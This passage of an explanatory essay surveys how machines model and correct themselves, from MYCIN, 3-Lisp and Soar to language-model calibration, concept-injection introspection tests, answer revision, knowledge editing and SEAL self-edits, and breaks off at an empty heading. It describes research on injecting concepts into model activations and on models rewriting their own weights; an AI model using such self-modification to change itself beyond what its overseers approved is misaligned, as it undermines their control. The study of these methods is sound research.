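A system can avoid the contradiction by leaving the predictor out of what it predicts. The robots' body models do this, since the arm bends the same way whatever the model predicts. A system can also run a copy of itself with one check switched off to find out what it would have done without that check. The answer may be exactly right about the copy even though the original does something else.

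A program that saves records of its decisions can study them in full. If a chain of rules ended in a wrong diagnosis, the program could rerun the case from the record, changing one rule at a time. This would help with the credit assignment problem that held up the MYCIN group, although someone would still have to supply the right diagnosis.

McCarthy's example of the male patient with amniotic fluid requires even less of a self-model. MYCIN would only have had to search its list of about 500 rules to find that none connects a patient's sex with the places from which a doctor can take a culture. It would not have had to predict its own behaviour. Knowing that there ought to be such a rule is harder, because it takes knowledge about pregnancy, which even a complete self-model would not contain unless the machine already had it.

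## How well language models know themselves

MYCIN could have found its missing rule by searching a list, but a language model can't read through its own weights that way. When it describes itself, it may be repeating its training text, drawing conclusions from what it has just written, or introspecting. In introspection, an internal state causes the report directly, without inference from outward behaviour. A fluent answer looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have turned to narrower tests of whether a model can tell when its answers are right, predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can, and detect a change inside itself.

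### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gives 50 answers with 90% confidence is calibrated if 45 are right and overconfident if only 30 are.

Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. Two models might each get 70 of 100 questions right. One reports 70% confidence every time. The other reports 95% on 60 questions and gets 57 of them right, then reports 32.5% on the other 40 and gets 13 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence shows which answers to doubt. If a specialist gets 80% right on any group of these questions, the second model can hand over its 40 doubtful ones, for a total of 57 + 32 = 89 right. The first model has no basis for choosing, so the total is 70 if it hands over nothing and 80 if it hands over everything.

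In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had language models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The larger models did fairly well at both, though their advance predictions were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. A model could partly succeed by learning which questions are hard for everyone. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) notes that Kadavath's group checked for this by testing whether models could predict their own knowledge better than other models could. The results were mixed but generally positive.

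Later training can damage calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before its final stages of training, but much less closely afterwards. Newer models' confidence can also be badly misplaced. In Moshkov and colleagues' olympiad experiment, the general model repeatedly gave full marks to proofs that the jury considered wrong. Grading proofs tests a model's judgement of written work more than its knowledge of itself, but a system that corrects itself would need both.

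### Predicting their own behaviour

A model that knows itself should be able to predict what it will do, but so might anyone who has watched it for long enough. Binder and colleagues therefore compared each model with an observer that had the same evidence:

1. They gave model A many prompts and recorded its answers.
2. They trained A to answer questions about these prompts, such as what the second character of its answer would be.
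3. They trained model B on the same questions about A, with the same correct answers.
4. Both models then predicted A's behaviour on sets of prompts that were not in the training data, without writing out any reasoning.

If a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, it seems to have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself was 49.4%, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. Giving the observer more training examples did not close the gap.

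In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, with no questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had relied on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

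Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. If someone asks for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount", the network might first compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict details of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story. That failure also limits the practical value of the result, because anyone can find out what a model would say to a short prompt by running it. On a more useful question, whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

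Later studies disagree about privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Training helped greatly, but a model trained on the other's behaviour did just as well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict how often they would behave in certain ways on a set of test questions. When given only an abstract description of the behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.04 with the measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Seeing their own measured history raised this to 0.19, and seeing the exact questions raised it to 0.24. But a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same history, so the useful information was in the record, whichever model read it.

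By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps an observer predict its other answers. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning that many models write before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, had an advantage too. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in leading models, though the ability did not transfer easily from one task to another.

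These studies may have reached different results partly because they tested different things. A network may be able to simulate its next word, but it can't simulate hundreds of long conversations to estimate how often it will do something. This would explain why *Looking Inward* found an advantage and *Strangers to Themselves* did not, but it doesn't explain the positive results for explanations.

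Researchers also disagree about whether introspection requires a model to know itself better than an outsider could. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They count this as a minimal case of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a higher standard, because another model might be able to infer the temperature from the same text. It requires a model to be more reliable about itself than any outside method that uses no more computation.

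### Injecting a concept

Tests of whether models can report their internal states have had a similar problem. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a number they compute from a model's activations. The model sees some labelled examples and has to predict the group for new sentences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that a simple classifier given only the input words did at least as well as the model. When the groups were arbitrary, so that a sentence's meaning no longer indicated its group, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

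Concept injection avoids this problem by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, developed the test, which works as follows:

1. The researcher records the model's activations when a prompt asks about bread, and subtracts the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents "bread".
2. The prompt tells the model that a researcher may inject a thought, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
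3. In some trials, the researcher adds the list, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer of the network.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for introspection. A model's report of its own state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. The dependence must be internal, so a model noticing something strange in its own writing doesn't count. The model must also represent the state as a state, and not just be inclined to say a word such as "bread". Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for this last criterion.

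With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. To count as a success, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept. In one failed trial, it denied detecting an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

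Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a self-correcting system might need to do. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said it was an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intentional if the researchers had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations. It evidently used those activations, not just the text, to judge whether the word was its own.

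*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how detection works in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. Some of the network's features, called gates, push it toward answering "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of weaker features, called evidence carriers, respond to various disturbances and suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the main gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

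The ability to detect injections came from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the ability appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, but not when it learned only by imitating good answers.

### What the model detects

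Language models can detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. One of them, Qwen3-235B, detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. About 75% of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept was.

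In another experiment, the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but when the injection was in later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. So many of the correct names in the original test probably came from the injection still pushing the model toward the word while it wrote. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something is unusual and then make up an explanation.

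They still conclude that the models introspect, but the answers to their control questions are a reason for caution. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, Qwen detected injections more often than it said yes to these control questions, so a tendency to say yes can't explain all of its detections.

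Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect a change to their activations or just notice that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When the researchers added the option of reporting a manipulation of the text, the models still could not tell the two cases apart. Llama mostly chose "injected thought", and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Success on the original test could therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual, though this doesn't prove that the models can't introspect.

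Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a test that a bias toward "yes" can't affect. They injected a disturbance into one of nine numbered sentences and had the model identify which one. OLMo 3 32B, without any of the later training, was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. But a simple probe could recover the location from the activations with 98.3% accuracy very early in training, when the model itself was still at chance, and with 37.2% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

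The disturbance therefore leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the network has learned anything. To succeed, the model only has to learn to use that trace, which is much easier than inspecting its own reasoning. The early results also show that information can be present in a network long before the network can report it. Performance also depended heavily on the experimental setup. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from the first layer to the seventh, the finished model's accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7%.

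### Causal bypassing

An accurate report can also be misleading if it doesn't come from the state it describes. An experimenter's change may alter both the internal state and the report, but by separate paths. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this causal bypassing, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* explains.

A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. Suppose training makes a model prefer risky bets and separately teaches it to call itself bold. Because the description is accurate and appears only after the training, it could be mistaken for introspection. But if an engineer later makes the model cautious by some other method, it may still call itself bold. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to change the model's preference in a way that can affect its self-description only through that preference.

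A model may name an injected concept without monitoring itself, because adding "bread" to its activations makes the word "bread" more likely either way. Detecting that a concept was injected is less open to this objection, because the numbers that represent bread have no obvious connection to the idea of an injection. Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against this kind of bypassing.

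Singh and colleagues don't think this settles the matter. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew too large. Its internal state would cause the report, but few people would call this introspection. The circuit in Gemma is more elaborate than a threshold, since it combines evidence from many kinds of disturbance, but that doesn't prove the network represents its own states as such.

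This dispute matters less for the conjecture's third premise than for theories of mind. By Minsky's definition, even a crude alarm is a self-model for the question of whether something unusual has happened, but it is of little use for answering other questions.

### Training better self-reports

Training can improve self-reports considerably. Singh and colleagues call an experiment by Plunkett and three colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. In it, GPT-4o learned to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person chose among items of one kind, such as apartments or refrigerators, by weighing five features. The researchers picked the weights at random and showed the model thousands of choices based on them, but never the weights themselves.

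The model's reports of how much each feature mattered correlated at 0.54 with the weights implied by its choices. Without this training, the correlation was 0.10, so common sense about apartments was little help. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for kinds of choice not among those examples. It also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for preferences that the researchers had not given the model. But causal bypassing is still possible, because the model may have stored a separate fact about its preferences while learning the choices and recalled it later.

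Models can also learn to detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a model to detect up to 95.5% of them and name 71.2%, with no false alarms. The training also made the model refuse requests less reliably. In Gemma, disabling the mechanism behind refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. One likely reason is that developers train models to deny having thoughts, which seems to suppress accurate reports as well as false ones. Tests on ordinary models may therefore underestimate what their networks can detect.

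An injected thought is an artificial event, so success at detecting one may not help in normal use. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) describes training models to report things that happen in every calculation. Proprioception is people's sense of where their limbs are. One test question is which expert in layer 17 of a mixture-of-experts model ranked highest for the word "cat". The layer has 256 experts, so a random guess would almost always be wrong. Nobody can read the answer off the text, but researchers can check it exactly. Geiping reports that the models learned to answer such questions without losing other abilities.

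The training has to use the current version of the model at every step. Each adjustment to the weights can change which experts the router picks, so old records would describe an earlier version of the network. A model trained on them would have to guess the answers from the text. A system that rewrites its own weights would face the same problem, because any revision could make its reports about itself out of date.

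### Self-knowledge for repairs

Suppose a language model has learned the wrong dose of a drug. To correct the mistake, it would first need a sign that its answer is doubtful. Calibration can provide this, and it is the best-established kind of self-knowledge, at least for familiar kinds of question. The ability to detect patterns injected into its internal activity would probably not help, because the network may process a false belief learned in training just as it processes a true one, with no disturbance to detect.

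The model would also have to find the source of the error, and the evidence that models can do this is the weakest. Even when models detect a disturbance, they usually can't say what it is. Geiping's models can report which expert the router chose, but the experts in such models don't hold separate subjects, so that report wouldn't help locate the false belief about the drug. The model would then need to predict how a correction would affect its other answers. Models have successfully predicted their own short outputs, but researchers dispute whether they have any special insight into their behaviour beyond that.

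A merged system might avoid some of these difficulties by keeping more of its self-model outside the network. *Strangers to Themselves* found that a measured record of a model's behaviour was more useful to an outside analyst than to the model itself. A system could keep such a record of its answers and errors and have a separate program study it. It could also store drug doses in an external knowledge base and find and change a single entry there, as MYCIN's editors could. The third premise allows both arrangements, since it requires only that the system as a whole can answer questions about itself.

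## How a system can reason about its own reasoning

A record of past errors helps a system correct itself only if it changes how the system reasons next time. Brian Cantwell Smith illustrated this with a canoeist who falls into a river and works out that he should have leaned downstream as he left an eddy. His reflection is useless if he capsizes the same way again, or if he can't remember what he was doing before he fell in. Smith (1982) concluded in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* that information has to pass both ways between ordinary reasoning and reasoning about it.

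Reflection here means reasoning about one's own reasoning in a way that can change it. Introspection, by contrast, can end with a report, as when a language model names a concept that researchers have injected into it and then carries on as before. Reflection also differs from thinking for longer, as a chess program does when it searches two moves deeper. The program reflects if it detects that the last million positions it examined haven't changed its preferred move and searches elsewhere for that reason.

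### 3-Lisp

Smith designed 3-Lisp, a programming language in which programs can reflect. Usually, a program has no access to what its interpreter, the program that carries out its instructions, is doing. In Smith's example, an engineer might want to advise a program for repairing electronic circuits to check capacitors first because they fail more often than resistors. This is advice about how to reason, and in most systems someone would have to rewrite the reasoning engine to make the program follow it. Giving the program a description of a better reasoner wouldn't be enough, because the program could draw conclusions about that reasoner and still reason in the old way.

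A 3-Lisp program can call a "reflective procedure", which runs at the interpreter's level and receives three things:

- the expression that the interpreter was about to process
- the environment, which records the current values of the program's variables
- the continuation, which represents what the interpreter will do with the result

The procedure can inspect these, change them and let the program resume. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) uses this to build a way to exit a search early. Suppose a program searches through nested subproblems and finds the answer 60 levels down. Normally it would have to pass the answer back through all 60. In 3-Lisp, it can save the continuation from before the search began, then discard the current one and pass the answer directly to the saved one. Many languages have an exit like this built in, but a 3-Lisp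 user can write one in a few lines.

The interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so another interpreter has to run it, and a program can reflect on that one too. Smith therefore defined the language as an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below. Des Rivières explains that a finite computer can run this language because the interpreters above some level are "boring". They only process the interpreter's own standard code, so the computer can leave them out without changing the result. The simplest method is to start with one interpreter and restart with an extra level whenever the program reflects higher than expected. This is too slow for practical use, but it shows that a finite number of levels is enough unless a program keeps reflecting on its own reflection without end, in which case it would never finish.

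3-Lisp gives a program access to its own workings but no guidance on what to change. Smith did not consider it fully reflective, because a program can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but cannot state that x is 3. The program therefore can't state a claim about its own reasoning either, such as that checking capacitors first saves time.

### Soar

Soar, a general-purpose system dating from the early 1980s, reflects when it gets stuck. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Soar's rules propose possible actions, compare them and carry out the chosen one. Soar gets stuck, or reaches an "impasse", when the rules propose nothing, can't settle on one proposal, or don't specify how to carry out the chosen action.

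Suppose that a robot has to reach another room, and its rules propose three doors without ranking them.

1. Soar detects the tie and opens a substate, a separate workspace for resolving it.
2. In the substate, the robot uses a model of its actions to imagine going through each door, and finds that the middle one leads closest to the goal. If it gets stuck here too, Soar opens another substate.
3. The robot records a preference for the middle door. This breaks the tie, and the substate closes.
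4. Soar traces the reasoning backward to find which facts about the original situation the preference depended on. It makes these the conditions of a new rule, with the preference as the conclusion.

Laird calls the last step chunking. The next time those conditions hold, the new rule applies at once and the robot doesn't have to stop and think. (*How a machine revises what it knows* covers other lasting changes to stored knowledge.)

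Chunking ensures only that the rule follows from the reasoning in the substate. If the robot's model of the building is wrong, the rule may be wrong too, and the robot will no longer reach the impasse that made it think about the choice. Soar also doesn't use chunking for decisions that depend on numerical preferences, because the same situation might lead to a different choice next time.

A more serious limit on self-correction is that Soar's automatic reflection starts when its rules fail to produce a decision, not when they produce a bad one. MYCIN accepted amniotic fluid from a male patient without getting stuck. A Soar system with the same gap in its rules would not reach an impasse there, so it would not automatically start the reflection that might find the gap.

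### The value of computation

A system that isn't stuck may still benefit from more thought, and one that is stuck may do better to guess. In the late 1980s Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Eric Wefald proposed treating each step of thinking as an action with a benefit and a cost. The net value of a computation is

(expected value of the best option afterwards) − (value of the best option now) − (cost of the computation).

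If the computation can't change the choice, the first two terms are equal and only the cost remains.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a system has to choose one of three plans. Plan A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, so its average is 0. Plan B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, so its average is 1. The system knows the value of plan C. It can run a simulation that reveals the exact value of A or of B, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from the value it ends up with.

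Suppose that C is worth 1. If the system simulates B, half the time it finds 1.75 and chooses B, and half the time it finds 0.25 and chooses C. The average result is 1.375, so the net value of the simulation is 1.375 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.175. The same calculation for other values of C gives:

| Value of plan C | Net value of simulating A | Net value of simulating B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.075 |
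| 1 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.075 |

When C is worth 1.5, neither simulation is worth running, so the system should just choose C. At the lower values, it should simulate a plan first. Which plan it should simulate depends on C's value, even though that value is already known.

The calculations in the table assume that each simulation is the last. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* makes this assumption to keep the calculation simple, while showing that it doesn't hold in general. It fails in the first row of the table. Simulating B doesn't seem worthwhile on its own, but if B turns out to be worth only 0.25, the system can then simulate A, which is well worth doing because the best alternative is only 0.5. With this second step included, starting with B has a net value of 0.075, which is better than starting with A. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever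 a system that looks one step ahead decides to keep thinking, the best possible policy would too. The system's error is to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

Working out the best sequence of computations can take longer than solving the original problem, so some shortcut is necessary. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) tested one in Othello. The program repeatedly examined the position with the highest net value, and made its move when no position had a positive one. It won six of eight games against a standard program that searched to a depth of six and scored positions in the same way, and it examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. However, eight games is a small sample, and the position count doesn't include the effort of deciding which positions to examine.

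The Othello program could estimate the value of a computation from statistics on earlier positions. A system that answers open-ended questions would need a similar estimate of how likely further reasoning is to improve its answer, which depends on how well it can predict its own errors. An overconfident model will stop reasoning too soon on the questions it gets wrong.

### Language models that reconsider their answers

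A language model can reread what it has written, but unlike a 3-Lisp program, it can't inspect or alter the calculation that produces its words. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a system needs an adequate description of its own workings to improve itself completely without outside help, and that there is no evidence that current models have one. They present this as a judgement about how developers build the models, not as a consequence of a theorem.

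Rereading can still help a language model when it has outside feedback. In 2023 Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, in which a model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a note on what went wrong, and tries again with the note in its prompt. Later that year Jie Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning, and their answers often got worse. The two results are compatible because Reflexion's feedback indicated when there was something to correct. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) makes the general point that improvement with outside feedback doesn't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

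The models in these early experiments are now obsolete, but the problem has persisted in some newer ones. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without new information. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. It fell for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations.

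Whether reconsidering helps depends partly on how good the model already is. If a is its initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers it repairs, and H the share of right answers it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)R − aH.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, got 1,220 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right. When it reconsidered its answers, it corrected 27 of the 99 wrong ones (27%) and spoiled 31 of the right ones (2.5%). It ended with four fewer right answers because it had so many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. At the same rates, a model that started with 50% right would have gained about 12 percentage points. As models improve, they have to become much less likely to spoil right answers for reconsidering to raise their scores.

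The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least. Pressing the models harder to switch answers introduced more errors than it corrected.

Some of the gains may have little to do with reflection. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K even though it changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Similar models usually solve most of these problems when they can write out their working, so the low starting score suggests that the first attempt left too little room for this. The second attempt may have helped mainly by giving the model more room to work through the problem.

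### Models trained to reason

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Because the training rewards correct final answers, it also reinforces any habit of rechecking that leads to them. OpenAI's o3 apparently learned this way to write a second, simpler program to test its first. Such a model may correct itself several times before answering, so asking it to reconsider afterwards measures only the further improvement. A verifier scores the model's answers largely during training, and the model then uses what it has learned on tasks where nothing scores it.

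Zhang included several models of this general type. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was trained to imitate the written reasoning of a model trained with reinforcement learning, corrected 48% of its wrong GSM8K answers and changed 4% of its right answers to wrong ones, raising its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. But the study didn't compare versions of one model with and without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much that training contributed. The study also limited the length of the reasoning, which cut off about half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first attempts on GSM8K. Some of that model's corrections may have come from getting further on the second attempt.

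Zhang also tested whether a separate program could predict from the first answer when a second attempt would help, which is a small version of the value-of-computation problem. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, keeping every first answer gave 80.8% accuracy and always accepting the revision gave 72.3%, while choosing case by case gave 86.0%. The program was too cautious with Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, leaving accuracy at 56.1% when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that the test questions were separate from those used to tune the program.

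### Whether a system can judge its own work

A sceptic can object that a system judging itself will repeat its own mistakes. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions wrongly, and its check also fails on 20% of questions. If these failures are independent, only 4% of all answers will be wrong and still pass the check. If the same false beliefs cause both, so that they fall on the same questions, the check will miss every wrong answer.

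One of Zhang's models, OLMo 3 7B, came close to the second case. It answered 533 of the GSM8K problems correctly, but when asked whether to keep or change each answer, it explicitly chose to keep 869, so at least 336 of the answers it kept were wrong. It corrected none of its errors. More capable models can fail this way too. The olympiad system built by Moshkov and colleagues, for example, accepted a proof of a false claim. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also cite evidence that flawed reflection can strengthen a model's mistaken beliefs.

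The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A system that often fails to find such an answer may still reliably recognise one. However, a given model may check answers badly even when checking is easy in principle. GPT-4, for example, failed to recognise its own correct graph colourings, although an ordinary program can check a colouring by comparing the colours of each pair of connected points.

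The reply is therefore strongest where the system can carry out the check by a different method from the one that produced the answer. It can run a program on test cases, substitute a solution back into an equation, compare a schedule with a list of constraints, or submit a formal proof to Lean. In these tasks the verifier can reject an answer that the model firmly believes. The outside critics that improved GPT-4o's travel plans relied on checks of this kind. (*Whether a system's improvements to itself can build on one another* considers whether a model can keep learning from the gap between what it can check and what it can produce.)

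The objection is strongest for remembered facts and for judgements that have no separate test. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will probably recall the same date when it checks. When asked to reconsider a yes-or-no question about a passage, it can only reread the passage, which may be why BoolQ had the most failures in Zhang's study. The objection applies only partly to prose proofs and medical advice. A model can check the algebra in each line of a proof by calculation, but it may overlook the same missing case twice. A program can check a prescription against a list of drug interactions, but checking the diagnosis may require a test result or seeing how the patient responds.

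## How a machine revises what it knows

When a check reveals an error, the system has to change what it knows without creating new errors. Adding a fact is usually easy because nothing already stored has to change. Replacing a belief is harder because the system has to keep its other beliefs consistent with the new one. Physicians revised MYCIN's knowledge by hand, but the conjecture's fourth premise requires a merged system to revise its own knowledge and to be right most of the time.

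### Three beliefs that can't all be true

McCarthy's trick on MYCIN provides a small example. Suppose that a medical program believes A and B, and a user then enters C:

- A: the patient is male.
- B: male patients have no amniotic fluid.
- C: the culture came from amniotic fluid.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a logical theory of such changes, now known as AGM after their initials. It describes three operations on a set of beliefs K, which includes everything that follows from those beliefs:

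- Expansion, K + C, adds C and its consequences and removes nothing. Here the result is a contradiction, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that every drug is safe.
- Contraction, K − p, gives up a belief p and as little else as possible. To stop believing that the culture did not come from amniotic fluid, the program also has to give up A or B, because together they imply it.
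- Revision makes room for the new belief and then adds it: K \* C = (K − not C) + C.

The theory requires the revised set to be consistent and to contain C, but it doesn't determine whether to drop A or B. That depends on how firmly the program holds each belief, which AGM calls entrenchment, and someone has to supply that ranking. A clerk can easily tick the wrong box for a patient's sex, while facts about anatomy seldom change, so the program should probably drop A.

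AGM also gives new information priority over old, which would have been a mistake with MYCIN, because McCarthy had made up the new claim, C. Later theories let a program reject a new claim. The program then has to choose among all three beliefs, and the sensible next step is to ask the physician.

### Keeping the reasons for each belief

Dropping A isn't enough if the program has already drawn conclusions from it. It may have inferred that the patient isn't pregnant, and therefore that it can recommend tetracycline, an antibiotic that doctors usually avoid in pregnancy. In 1979 Jon Doyle, at MIT, described a program called a truth maintenance system, which handles this by storing the reasons for each belief alongside the belief.

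When the program withdraws A, the system looks up every belief that depended on A and withdraws those that have no other support. It withdraws the conclusion about pregnancy and then the one about tetracycline, unless the program also has a negative pregnancy test on record. If two beliefs conflict, the system traces their reasons back to the original assumptions to find which ones could be wrong. In 1986 Johan de Kleer developed a version that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it, so a program can work with several competing explanations at once.

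With a record like this, NELL could have withdrawn its mistaken belief about computer files as soon as someone corrected the earlier one about internet cookies, though a person or program would still have had to identify that earlier mistake.

### Why weights are hard to revise

A language model has no list of reasons for the facts it contains, and those facts are stored in shared weights. Researchers can still change specific facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited one layer of a GPT model so that it gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and it usually gave the same answer when they reworded the question.

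Editing one fact in a language model often fails to update the facts that follow from it. If an edit gives a man a new son, the model should also name the boy as a brother of the man's daughter. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits this way and found that the leading methods did not consistently change related answers. A simple method that put the new fact in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged scored best.

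The basic edits are also less reliable than they first appeared. In 2025 Wanli Yang and colleagues reported that methods with success rates of about 96% in earlier tests succeeded only 38.5% of the time in more realistic ones. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word, so an early mistake could not affect the words that followed.

Further training has another problem, known as catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two, and it soon got most of the earlier sums wrong. A toy network with two weights shows how this happens. Its output is

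w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and both weights start at 1. It has already learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now a training program teaches it that (1, 0) should give 3. Only w₁ affects this answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network then gives 4 for the old input. It had room for both facts, since weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy them, but it would have found those weights only by training on both examples.

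Mixing old examples into new training is the standard remedy for forgetting, but it takes a lot of computation when the old examples are most of the internet. Recent methods try to limit how much of the model changes. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) gave a model a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that new text used far more than ordinary text did. Learning a set of new facts this way lowered the model's score on an older question-answering test by 11%. Training all the weights taught it the new facts about equally well but lowered that score by 89%.

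Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitating examples does, for the same gain on a new task. They attribute this to reinforcement learning strengthening answers the model already sometimes gives, which changes the model less. In January 2026 they applied a similar idea to learning from demonstrations. A copy of the model with a worked example in its prompt teaches a copy without one. In their tests, one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

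These are real advances in preventing forgetting, but a method that protects everything the model already knows will also protect its false beliefs, unless something identifies them for revision.

### SEAL

In the experiments so far, people chose the training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method by which a model writes its own:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications.
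2. A training program adjusts the model's weights using this text.
3. The adjusted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning favours the kinds of self-edit that led to better answers.

The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training directly on the passages and 47.0% after training on the self-edits, slightly more than after training on notes written by GPT-4.1. Writing out the implications partly addresses the problem Cohen and colleagues found, because the model trains on a fact's consequences as well as the fact.

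However, SEAL mostly adds knowledge. The model absorbed information from passages, and the method did not have to find an old belief that conflicted with it. The rewards also depended on questions with known answers. When the researchers applied self-edits one after another, the model's performance on earlier passages declined.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system means to change itself so that it does better at a task. It could rewrite the software around the model as well as the weights. In practice, both this study and SEAL restrict self-edits to training data and training settings, because the wider range of changes is hard to build and test. (*Whether a system's improvements to itself can build on one another* covers programs that rewrite their own code.)

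### ARC-AGI-3

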